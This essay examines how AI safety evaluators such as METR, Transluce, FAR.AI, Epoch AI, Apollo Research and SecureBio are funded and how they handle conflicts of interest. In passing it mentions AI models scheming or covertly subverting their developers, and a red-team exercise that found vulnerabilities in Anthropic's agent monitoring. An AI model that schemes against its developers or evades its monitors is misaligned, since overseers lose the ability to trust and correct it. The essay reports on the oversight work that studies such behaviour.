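# Funding disclosure and no-industry-money policies at AI safety evaluators

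## How AI safety evaluators are paid and why the source matters

AI safety evaluators are outside organisations that test advanced AI models or assess the safety practices of the companies that build them. They work mostly on models from frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which develop the most capable general systems. The work requires a lot of computing power and skilled researchers whom those same companies would like to hire. Much of the private money available to pay for this has some connection to the AI industry. Since 2023, several evaluators have published rules on which funding they will accept.

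### What an evaluator does and why companies allow it

Some of the work is testing a model shortly before its release to measure what it can do on hard tasks, or how it behaves when it has a chance to deceive. Other work is closer to auditing. A company writes an argument that its model is safe, and the evaluator judges whether the evidence supports it. METR, the best-known evaluator, does both. Its *Updates* for 2026 include pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reviews of several Anthropic risk reports, and a three-week exercise in which a staff member attacked the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

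An evaluator's findings can be unwelcome to the company it evaluates. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported that claim.

Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to answer publicly for its safety decisions but cannot publish everything behind them. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. An outside evaluator can review this material privately and publish a conclusion. A good report presumably also helps the company with customers and legislators. But because readers cannot see the evidence themselves,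 the arrangement only works if they trust the evaluator, which is why the source of the evaluator's income matters.

AI companies have mostly granted access voluntarily, so they have usually decided which evaluators get it and how much they can see. When the team that became METR tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release in March 2023, it worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to publish its findings, and never saw the final version of GPT-4. Later arrangements were more formal but often still narrow. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how, until recently, outside tests often covered only the finished model just before its public release, too late to catch dangers that arise while a company trains a model or uses it internally.

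California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI evaluators in September 2026, Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. One concerns standards for "independent verification organizations", and the other creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom left a panel of experts to decide whether to make the developers of the most powerful systems let evaluators in at all.

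### The evaluators, and September 2026

Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, started METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in 2022 as ARC Evals, a team inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The team announced in September 2023 that it would separate from the center, and took its current name that December. It studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them.

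Four other organisations come up repeatedly in discussions of evaluators and money:

- Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory, led by Jacob Steinhardt, that builds tools for examining AI systems and their behaviour.
- FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that Adam Gleave co-founded in 2022, looks for ways to break models' safeguards, among other safety research.
- Epoch AI is best known for tracking trends in computing power and model capability. It also builds benchmarks, the standard tests on which people compare models, including a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath.
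- Apollo Research, which Marius Hobbhahn leads, concentrates on scheming. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines this as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals.

Who pays AI safety evaluators was a fairly specialist question until September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside the company. Amodei named METR as an example, committed Anthropic to the step whatever its rivals did, and cited as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged the same on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. By 18 September Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of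 Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had also posted in support, according to an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). METR was now a candidate for checking the promises on which an industry-wide slowdown might depend, and within days critics turned to its ties. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it was not, because METR was too close to the company and too small, and because Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had, which a bank cannot do to its regulator. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long supported work on AI risk. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements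 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, though Mowshowitz judges that the access falls short of what Altman had promised.

### How AI wealth reaches an evaluator

There are at least six routes.

- A company pays a fee for the testing. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported.
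- A company makes a grant. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropists, put money into the AI Safety Fund, which supports outside research on testing models.
- An employee makes a gift. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* concerns a large prospective source of such gifts.
- A company gives in-kind support, meaning help other than money. METR acknowledges "significant free tokens" from AI companies, tokens being the units in which those companies meter the use of their models.
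- A donor who holds shares in a company makes a grant. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's $124 million investment round in May 2021.
- The evaluator, or someone on its staff, owns the investment. A nonprofit that keeps its reserves in a broad stock-market fund owns a sliver of Microsoft and of Google's parent company, and a researcher who has left OpenAI may still hold its shares.

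A company that dislikes a report can stop a fee, a grant or a supply of free tokens, but it can't stop donations from someone like Tallinn. The concern with a donor who holds a stake in the company is that an evaluator may hesitate to publish something that would lower the value of that stake. This influence is weaker in that no one issues threats, but it is much harder to see, because nobody at the company has to do anything or even know about the grant. In SaferAI's case there is some evidence against simple favouritism, because *Who Funds the Watchdogs* itself cites three downgrades as a sign that the ratings are not merely friendly. The objection there is to the arrangement, which also includes an Anthropic researcher on SaferAI's advisory board, and it would apply however harsh the ratings were.

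The funding routes also overlap. An engineer who leaves Anthropic and keeps the shares is no longer an employee donor but a shareholder donor, although the wealth comes from the same source. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it, could reasonably count as the company or as a shareholder. An evaluator that writes a rule about "money from AI companies" has to decide whether the rule covers such cases or leave the question open.

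Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that Anthropic's founders and staff, together with the OpenAI Foundation, hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, The Next Web reported. By comparison, METR announced that donors had committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, around one five-thousandth of that amount. Most of the $370 billion is presumably still in shares, whose price could fall. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted in September that Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market, which would make it easier for its staff to sell shares and donate the proceeds.

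### What "independent" can mean

Nearly everyone in this debate wants independent evaluators, and people use the word for at least three different things.

The narrowest standard is that the evaluator takes no payment from the company it tests. METR meets this standard as far as cash is concerned, since it has accepted no funding from AI companies, but Accenture's work at Anthropic does not. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter set a different minimum, which would rule out evaluators that a frontier AI company owns or governs, evaluators that have other significant business with the company, and any reward that depends on the findings. An ordinary fee that is paid whatever the result could meet this minimum.

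Independence can also mean that an evaluator does not depend on any single payer. Anthropic's own definition, which leans this way, is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not rely on it financially. By that test, a very large consultancy might count as independent of a client whose fee it would hardly miss, while a small nonprofit living on one foundation's grants would be in a weak position even if the foundation had never owned a share in an AI company. Dependence is also dangerous for reasons unrelated to bias. Transformer recalls that charities counting on grants promised by the Future Fund, the giving vehicle of Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation, suffered when his fortune turned out to rest on fraud. The letter's signatories want funding mechanisms that leave evaluators confident they can survive an unflattering report, which concerns dependence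 more than the source of the money.

In its most demanding sense, independence means that a reasonable outsider has no cause, financial or otherwise, to doubt the result. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where having lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as a conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, adds the movement of staff between the companies, the evaluators and the charities that fund them. Page Hedley, for example, was a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and a programme director at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum.

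The prospect of future benefits can bias an evaluator just as payments can. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) tells a parable about an evaluator whose sister still works at the company under test and offers him a much better-paid job there during the evaluation. He also fears that a lukewarm report would mean no invitation to the next evaluation. His organisation also gets money from their father's charity, and the siblings had asked their father to invest in the company. Even without the charity's money, the job offer and the hope of another invitation would be reason enough to doubt his report, although neither has involved a payment so far.

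Probably no working evaluator could fully meet this standard. The people who know how to test frontier models, including Barnes, have often worked at the companies that make them, and Anthropic lists both expertise and independence among the things evaluators need. Secrecy is also a problem. METR discloses at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz records that Apollo Research accepted similar terms at OpenAI, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. An evaluator with no financial conflicts of interest would face the same problem. But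 redaction makes funding matter more, because readers who can check less of the evidence have to rely more on the evaluator's character and incentives.

### Refuse, limit or disclose

An evaluator has a conflict of interest when it has a tie that could bias its judgement, or that could appear to a reasonable outsider to do so. When that tie is funding, the evaluator can refuse the money, limit it, or accept it and disclose it.

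Refusing industry money is the easiest policy to explain and the most expensive. METR turns down cash from AI companies and donations from frontier AI company employees, and it can afford to because other donors have been generous. In an appeal for donations, Transluce said that earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding and that it planned to grow that revenue into a sustainable business. It said donations would let it put the public interest first when commercial incentives conflict with it. An evaluator with that plan cannot simply refuse customers. Evaluators that do refuse company money still depend on donors, so it matters what those donors own.

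An evaluator can accept company money and still limit its influence. It might cap the share of income that comes from any one company, keep staff with personal ties off the relevant assessments, or accept only fees that do not vary with the result. The money could also pass through a pooled fund, which combines many donors' contributions and chooses the recipients itself, so that the company being tested no longer picks its evaluator. When Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture, it conceded that pooled or government funding would be better. The weakness of these limits is that outsiders need figures to check them, such as accounts showing how much of the evaluator's income comes from each company.

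Disclosure is the least demanding response to a conflict of interest, but it doesn't remove the conflict, and readers must decide how much to discount the result. Evaluators can combine it with stricter responses. METR refuses company cash but accepts company tokens and acknowledges them. Its stated policy is to mitigate conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Critics can also use disclosures against an evaluator. Gyges praised METR for being open about its staff's social ties, then used that admission as the first piece of evidence that METR could not be a check on Anthropic.

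## What evaluators' policies refuse, limit and allow

METR, Transluce, FAR.AI, Epoch AI, Apollo Research and SecureBio have each published something about whose money they accept. SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit that tests what AI models can do with dangerous biology and how well their safeguards work.

The documents differ a lot in form. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, has numbered clauses and definitions. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) gives some details of an internal policy. SecureBio has a page of principles and a separate conflict-of-interest policy. FAR.AI's rules cover consulting work, Epoch's are in an FAQ, and METR's funding rules are a few sentences on its website. An omission from Transluce's policy probably means more than the same omission from METR's,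 because short web pages leave many things out.

### Fees from AI companies

Of the six, METR makes the strongest statement about company money, saying that it "has not accepted" any funding from AI companies. This wording does not rule out accepting such funding in the future. METR is firmer about donations from their employees, which it says it "cannot accept". It may intend both statements as rules, but only the second is worded as one. METR does not object to fees as such, since a small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office, a public body.

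The other five take fees from AI companies or are willing to. Only FAR.AI sets a numerical limit. Its consulting policy, in *We are committed to transparency*, caps revenue from for-profit AI developers, or from charities acting on their behalf, at 10% of its total annual revenue.

The cap limits dependence well, because most organisations could survive losing a tenth of their income. However, it tightens when other income falls, which is when the money would be most welcome. If FAR.AI's other income fell from $9 million to $4.5 million, the largest fee it could accept would fall from $1 million to $500,000. The cap also applies to all developers combined, so a single company could supply the whole 10%.

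FAR.AI charges for its work because free work would subsidise private companies. For-profit developers pay market rates where practical, and nonprofits and public bodies are offered discounts. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives the same reason for setting prices at least as high as those of industry consultants. Apollo wants evaluation to develop into something like an established industry in which evaluators get fair pay, and until a better mechanism exists, it generally asks clients for fair market value.

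By this reasoning, METR's donors are paying for safety work that some of the world's richest companies could easily afford. METR could reply that it does the work for the public, and that the public is better served if the company isn't the customer. The subsidy argument seems fairly weak as a point about the companies, since an evaluation costs very little compared with developing a frontier model. It is stronger as a point about donors, because money they spend on testing a rich company's model can't go to research that no company would buy.

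According to its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover the costs of an assessment, takes no funding for other assessments, and discloses in each public report whether it received funding. OpenAI, for example, covered the costs of SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5.

An evaluator that charges only for costs has less to lose from annoying a client than one that relies on the profit, an advantage that none of the six mentions. Epoch uses its profits from paid work mainly to subsidise its public research, so losing a large client would presumably mean less of that research. But an evaluator that charges only for costs doesn't build up reserves from contracts, and stays dependent on whoever funds the rest of its work.

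### What the payer may not control

Apollo Research and SecureBio both refuse any payment that depends on their results. Apollo also turns down work that would lead to its research being misrepresented. Transluce more broadly refuses funding that would give the funder editorial control or put any area of research off limits.

A ban on results-based pay is the minimum one would expect, but it doesn't address an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Publication rules probably matter more because they determine whether anyone hears about an unwelcome finding.

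SecureBio shows its reports to developers before publication so that they can point out confidential business information, but it doesn't let them remove results that make a model look bad. When it redacts something, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, so that the company can't present SecureBio's findings out of context.

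FAR.AI's terms are more mixed. It keeps the right to publish insights that reveal no confidential information, and it reports having turned down contracts that restricted its rights. It may withhold a finding to prevent harm, for instance until a company has patched a vulnerability, but not to protect the company from competitive damage. However, it signs non-disclosure agreements and may assign the intellectual property in the work to the client, so it often cannot comment on its tests of unreleased models. It insists on remaining free to comment on publicly available models. A company could therefore keep FAR.AI's pre-release findings private, but FAR.AI could later test the released model at its own expense and publish the results. This safeguard would not help people who wanted the findings before the release.

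Epoch has no list of prohibited terms. Before taking on a partner, it asks itself six questions:

- Will the partner make important decisions that affect the trajectory of AI?
- Will the project deepen Epoch's understanding of AI?
- Will the work be public?
- Will Epoch have full editorial independence over whatever it can publish?
- Can Epoch learn from the partner?
- Is Epoch getting a good deal?

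Only the questions about publication and editorial independence have much to do with bias. The question about important decisions may favour the clients whose money raises the most concern about bias, since few organisations affect the trajectory of AI more than the frontier companies, although Epoch AI has governments especially in mind. All the questions are considerations to weigh, so a project could presumably go ahead despite a poor answer to one of them. Epoch makes exceptions on publication, for example when it advises governments on sensitive subjects. Its firmest commitment is to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. Its list of partners since 2024 includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, though it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

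### When the evaluator is itself a business

Of the six evaluators, only Apollo is commercial. Apollo Research (2026) announced in *Apollo Research is becoming a PBC* that it is leaving the nonprofit that hosted it and becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It expected demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. The investment firm 50Y led its first funding round, which about nine other investors joined. Philanthropy still pays for part of Apollo's research and governance work.

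Apollo's published norms, which predate this change by two months, rule out investments and miscellaneous grants from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anthropic, for example, could pay Apollo for an evaluation but could not buy a stake in it. The norms contain no rule about investors who also own shares in AI companies. This gap matters more for a for-profit evaluator than for a charity, because an investor expects a return and may have a say in how the company is run. Apollo has tried to limit that influence by reserving the third seat on its board, and a sixth if the board grows that large, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. The first such director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The board had three seats at the time of the announcement, so the reserved seat carries one vote in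 three for now.

Apollo is also building products, starting with tools that monitor AI agents as they write code, and is prioritizing customers at the frontier of developing or using such agents. Some of these customers could be companies whose models Apollo evaluates. Its published norms cover grants and investments but not product sales. Large sales to companies it evaluates would conflict with the minimum standard in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter.

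### Gifts from employees

METR's rule on gifts from AI lab employees has become much stricter. In a fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, with constraints such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping these gifts below half of METR's funding. Barnes said this in a footnote, as an example of the conflicting incentives to which METR was "definitely not immune". The post seems to date from 2025, because a commenter congratulated METR on winning a grant "last year", which the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, awarded in October 2024.

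METR now refuses all donations "made by or at the direction of" frontier AI company employees. The rule appears in its general description of its funding and in *Why donate?*, but neither page has a date or explains the change. *Why donate?* lists among METR's achievements a pilot report on risks across frontier AI companies, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November 2025, still describes such assessments as an aim. The current version of *Why donate?* is therefore probably from the very end of 2025 or later, though the sentence about employees could be older than the rest. It is unclear whether METR changed the rule before or after September 2026, when critics began to attack its ties to Anthropic.

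METR also broadened its statement about company money. In the 2025 post, it said it had not accepted payment from frontier labs "for running evaluations". The current wording covers funding from AI companies for any purpose.

The older rule on donations from employees mainly addressed their power within their companies. An executive who donates to METR may also help decide whether METR gets access to the next model, while an ordinary engineer has no such influence. But the engineer may own a lot of shares, and the old rule did not address that. The limit of half of METR's funding was also very loose, since employees of the companies it tests could have given nearly $7.5 million if METR had raised $15 million in a year.

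Barnes explains in the same post why refusing these gifts is expensive. METR has to follow increasingly complex arguments about how companies train their models and make them safe, so it needs to hire people who might otherwise work at those companies. AI companies' pay was "skyrocketing", and fundraising limited how many people METR could recruit. METR now advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI labs, whose employees' donations it turns down.

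In late 2025 METR estimated that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in the following year. Donors have since committed far more than that, so money doesn't seem to have been the obstacle Barnes feared, although it is unclear how much of it METR raised under the stricter rule. Few other evaluators could count on such support. Gifts from OpenAI and Anthropic employees made up 38% of Transluce's revenue in 2025, and under a rule like METR's, Transluce would have had to find that money elsewhere.

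Transluce accepts gifts from AI developers' employees and relies on disclosure. Each year it publishes the proportion of its revenue that comes from AI developers and their employees. When it publishes findings about a particular system, it also discloses whether it has received money from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors, or the employees of either. Including competitors is sensible because donations from Anthropic's staff could make an evaluator too harsh on OpenAI, as well as too gentle with Anthropic.

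FAR.AI, Epoch and Apollo have no published rule that mentions gifts from AI developers' employees, and SecureBio's principles don't mention them either. Apollo's ban on outside grants applies to organisations, and FAR.AI's cap applies to developers and the charities that act for them, so neither covers an engineer who donates from personal savings.

The two evaluators that address developers' employees, Transluce and METR, appear to leave out former employees. Transluce defines a developer employee as someone who worked for the developer at the time of the contribution, so a donor who resigns in November and gives in December falls outside the definition. METR doesn't define the term, but the plain meaning of "employees" would also exclude people who have left.

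METR's phrase "at the direction of" covers one obvious loophole, the donor-advised fund. This is a charitable account whose holder recommends grants, which the sponsoring charity pays in its own name. The phrase probably doesn't cover an employee who gives to a pooled fund and lets its managers choose the recipients. METR's supporters include pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform. For small donors, the rule may rely partly on honesty, because METR recommends giving through the website every.org, which passes donations on in batches.

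### Free tokens and computing credits

The only benefit METR accepts from AI companies is free access to models, which it has described in broader terms over time. An early statement, made when METR had no formal arrangements with any company, mentioned non-public access and computing credits "to support evaluation research". By 2025, according to Barnes, labs were giving METR free access for its evaluations, and several also provided continuous access for research not tied to a particular evaluation. METR now uses its free tokens for engineering as well as for evaluations and research.

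Free tokens are more worrying when METR uses them for its own engineering than when it uses them for testing. An evaluator can't test a model without using it, and if METR had to pay for those tokens, its donors' money would go to the company being tested. But METR would otherwise have to buy the tokens it uses for engineering, and would have to find the money if a company withdrew them. METR's description of its funding doesn't give the free tokens' value or set a limit on them. Barnes acknowledged the problem, and listed free access alongside employees' gifts as a conflicting incentive.

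Transluce is the only other evaluator of the six with an explicit rule on credits. It may accept them when they reduce the cost of evaluating a developer's system or of related research, and it discloses them in any publication for which it used them. But the policy defines funding as monetary donations or revenue, so the proportion that Transluce publishes each year probably doesn't include credits. If so, a developer could cover most of Transluce's computing costs without changing that figure. The ban on editorial control also refers to "funding", so read literally it doesn't cover credits either, although it is hard to believe that Transluce would accept credits that gave a developer editorial control.

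An evaluator can have a donor pay for its computing, so that the company can't cut off the supply. The money still goes to whichever companies sell the computing. In July 2026, for example, Epoch received $600,000 for its compute budget from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

### Donors and evaluators who own shares

None of the six has a published rule about donors who own shares in AI companies. Transluce comes closest, because it counts an organisation as an AI developer if the organisation is affiliated with a developer's activities and substantially the same people govern both. It names the OpenAI Foundation as an example, so a grant from that foundation would count as money from OpenAI. The rule would not treat a grant from an unconnected foundation as money from Anthropic, even if the foundation's endowment was largely Anthropic shares.

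The OpenAI Foundation gave $17.2 million to the Detection division of SecureBio, an evaluator whose separate AI division tests OpenAI's models. The Detection division builds systems for spotting new outbreaks. The foundation's endowment is a roughly one-quarter stake in OpenAI's for-profit company, and the two boards are almost identical. SecureBio keeps the leadership and budgets of its divisions separate. While the grant was under consideration, it published its assessment of GPT-5.5, which described serious weaknesses in the model's safeguards. That is decent evidence that the prospect of the money did not silence the AI division on that occasion, but it can't rule out evaluators becoming a little more generous over several years without anyone asking them to.

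The same organisations are much stricter about shares their own staff own. Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Transluce does the same for anyone with a significant interest, including one held through a spouse or dependant, and METR has a separate conflict policy for its assessments. Being stricter with the person who writes the report makes sense, but a donor who pays for several years of an evaluator's work may have more influence over it than a researcher with a few thousand dollars in shares.

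There are practical reasons for a policy not to cover donors' shares in AI developers. A foundation's portfolio changes constantly, evaluators can't easily check it, and nearly every endowment holds a small stake through index funds. A rule could avoid the last problem by covering only direct stakes. Transluce's policy already defines "direct equity" to exclude diversified funds, but Transluce wrote that definition for its own investments, and the organisation itself has committed to hold no equity in AI developers.

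Epoch, by contrast, invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. The idea is that these investments will do well in the scenarios where Epoch's work matters most, so it would have more money when it most needed it. This is a reasonable hedge, but it also means that an organisation that measures AI progress, and tests the models of companies such as Google DeepMind, gains when AI companies do well. Any one result from Epoch is unlikely to move a large company's share price much, so the direct incentive is probably small. Epoch does at least disclose these investments, which few donors to evaluators have had to do with theirs.

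Pooled funds raise a similar question about the original source of money. AI companies helped to pay for the AI Safety Fund, but Meridian Prime administers it independently, according to *AI Safety Fund* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by frontier AI companies. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo, FAR.AI and SecureBio. Apollo's grant, for work on monitoring AI agents for scheming, seems consistent with its norms if the fund counts as the donor, but doubtful if the companies behind the fund count as the donors. FAR.AI would have to decide whether the fund is a charity acting on developers' behalf. The fund's independent administration is a good argument that it isn't, but neither evaluator's published rules answer these questions.

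### The same million dollars by four routes

Suppose an evaluator has $9 million of other income this year and is about to test a model from a frontier AI company. It could receive another $1 million as a fee from the company, a gift from one of the company's engineers, computing credits, or a grant from an independent foundation that owns shares in the company. In the table, "no rule" means the published funding rules do not address the case, though an evaluator might still refuse or disclose the money.

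| Evaluator | Fee from the company | Gift from an engineer there | Computing credits from the company | Grant from a foundation that owns its shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Has never accepted one | Refuses | Accepts free tokens and acknowledges them, with no stated limit | No rule |
| FAR.AI | Accepts, but has then reached its 10% cap | No rule | No rule | No rule, unless the foundation acts on a developer's behalf, when the cap applies |
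| Transluce | Accepts, and requires the developer to disclose the payment too | Accepts and discloses | Accepts, and discloses in research that uses them | No rule, unless the developer and the foundation share substantially the same governance |
| Epoch AI | Accepts after weighing its six questions, and discloses | No rule, but lists donations of $70,000 or more | No rule | No rule, but lists donations of $70,000 or more |
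| Apollo Research | Accepts at fair market value | No rule | Unclear: refuses "miscellaneous grants" from companies it evaluates | No rule, unless Apollo also evaluates the foundation's own organisation |
| SecureBio | Accepts from some firms, up to the cost of the work, and discloses | No rule in its principles | No rule in its principles | No rule in its principles |

The amounts matter in only a few of these cases. With exactly $10 million in total, FAR.AI could accept the fee but nothing more from any developer that year. Transluce would report that 10% of its revenue came from developers and their employees if it received the million as a fee or as the engineer's gift, and probably 0% if it received the million as credits or from the foundation. SecureBio could take the full million only if the assessment cost that much. METR would have accepted the engineer's gift under its 2025 rule,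 since 10% is far below half, as long as the engineer was not a senior decision-maker.

If an engineer resigned from an AI developer, kept their shares in it and donated a month later, METR's published wording would not clearly prevent METR from accepting the donation. Transluce could leave such a donation out of its yearly figure for developers and their employees.

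## What published donor lists and revenue figures reveal

Donor lists and revenue figures can show how much money an evaluator has taken and from whom, which rules about acceptable funding don't. Evaluators publish this information in different forms. Epoch AI gives names, dates and amounts for its larger gifts, METR mostly gives names, Transluce gives percentages of its revenue, and FAR.AI has announced a yearly total and named its main funders. Readers worried about influence mostly want to know how badly an evaluator would suffer if it lost a particular donor, and only Epoch AI's format allows even a rough estimate.

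### Epoch AI's gifts

Epoch AI's funding page lists donations of $70,000 or more. The totals below add up each donor's gifts on that page as of November 2026.

| Donor | Listed gifts | Total | Share of stated amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 9 | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2 | $646,000 | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn | 1 | $600,000 | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | 1 | $400,000 | 0.8% |
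| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 1 | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| Sentinel Bio | 2 | $165,000 | 0.3% |
| Girish Sastry | 1 | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Carl Shulman | 1 | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 1 | Not stated | Unknown |
| All donors | 19 | $50,056,707 | 100% |

Coefficient Giving's grants, which go back to June 2022, make up roughly 96% of the money. The largest, $22.7 million for general support in October 2026, is 45% of the total. Without any of the gifts from 2026, Coefficient Giving's share is still 93%. Its share was lowest in 2025, at 86%.

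A donor list without amounts can make funding look broader than it is. If Epoch had published only the names of its nine donors, its funding would look fairly broad, since they include several individuals and a few foundations.

Epoch AI (2026) reported spending about $5 million in 2025, so the October grant would cover more than four years at that rate. It would run out sooner if spending kept growing by 70% a year, as it did in 2025. An evaluator that already has several years' funding has less reason to fear its funder than one waiting for a renewal. But Epoch's list gives only the month of each grant, so readers can't tell whether Coefficient Giving paid the whole sum at once or will pay it in instalments that it could stop.

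Epoch relies on Coefficient Giving, which is not an AI company. This reliance threatens Epoch's independence mainly if the grantmaker, or the people whose money it distributes, would gain or lose from what Epoch finds.

### What the 96% leaves out

The 96% is a share of listed gifts with stated amounts, not of Epoch's revenue. It excludes gifts below $70,000, the Schmidt Sciences gift and all income from contracts.

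The smaller gifts probably matter least, since even 20 donations of $60,000 would add only $1.2 million to the total. Epoch AI has become more open about them. An earlier version of its funding page, *Our Funding*, listed only donations above $100,000.

Contract income is a bigger gap. Epoch AI's list of collaborations and consultations has 17 entries since 2024, and eight of them are for frontier AI companies (three each for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and one each for xAI and Anthropic). None includes an amount. Some descriptions are also vaguer than they could be. One entry for Google DeepMind reads "Joint report", but according to Epoch's impact report, the company commissioned both a study of AI's likely progress to 2030 and a paper on comparing benchmarks. According to the same report, xAI and Google DeepMind each commissioned evaluations of their own models' mathematical ability. Readers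 can't tell from either source even roughly how much the two companies paid for these evaluations.

The line between a donor and a client can also be unclear. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, gave work for Sentinel Bio as an example of a paid service. Epoch's older funding page listed Sentinel Bio as a collaborator, with no amount, while the current page lists it as a donor, with two gifts. Epoch publishes amounts for gifts but not for contracts, so the public sees the figure only if Epoch classifies the payment as a gift.

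The 96% figure leaves out contract income, so it overstates Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch's total income, but it is fairly safe to conclude that Coefficient Giving has supplied most of the money. Epoch would need about $3.1 million of unlisted income since 2022 for the share to fall to 90%, and about $9.8 million for it to fall to 80%. For the share to fall to half, Epoch would need more than $45 million, which is hard to believe of an organisation that spent $5 million in 2025.

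Epoch raised $10.3 million "from donors and collaborators" in 2025, and its listed gifts from that year add up to $9,955,000, which leaves $345,000 for everything else. But Epoch also counted 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025. Even if the whole $345,000 came from them, they would have averaged less than $27,000 each, which is below the size at which Epoch says it may leave an engagement off its list. Epoch therefore probably counts money differently in its yearly totals than in its list. It might, for example, spread a large grant over several years in the totals but list it under the month of the award.

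The 2024 figures support the same conclusion. Epoch described the $10.3 million as 40% more than the year before, which implies about $7.4 million for 2024. The listed gifts from that year total only $4.2 million. The remaining $3.1 million or so could include fees (OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath around then), small donations, or part of a grant that Epoch listed under 2023.

Combining the two years reduces the timing problem. Epoch raised about $17.7 million over 2024 and 2025, and Coefficient Giving's listed grants from those years total $12.7 million, or 72% of that. The 72% figure is probably a better guide to Epoch's dependence in that period than the 96%, although it will be too low if the 2024 total includes money from an older Coefficient Giving grant.

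Epoch's 2024 tax return shows revenue of $180,010, according to Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*, a page on a website that republishes nonprofits' filings. Until early 2025, Epoch operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that takes in and manages money for a project. Most of Epoch's income presumably went through the sponsor's accounts and is missing from this figure.

### Epoch's investments

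Epoch AI also gives no figures for its investments in semiconductor and AI stocks. Its current funding page mentions them in answer to a question about whether it invests in AI. The older version disclosed them under the heading "Conflict of Interest", which made it clear why they mattered.

The size of the investment matters more now than it did then because Epoch has more money. If it put a tenth of the October 2026 grant into AI and semiconductor stocks, it would own about $2.3 million worth. That proportion is hypothetical, and the real one could be much smaller or larger.

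The conflict is probably less serious for Epoch's tests of AI models than for its research on the industry. Epoch publishes data on AI chip sales and data centre construction, and its clients include the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia, so investors evidently find some of its work useful. A fuller disclosure would include the proportion of its funds in these stocks, the names of any companies in which it holds shares directly, and whether it can trade on its findings before publishing them. Transluce's ban on owning equity in AI developers is much easier to check, and it also covers any other asset directly tied to the developers' value.

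### Names without amounts

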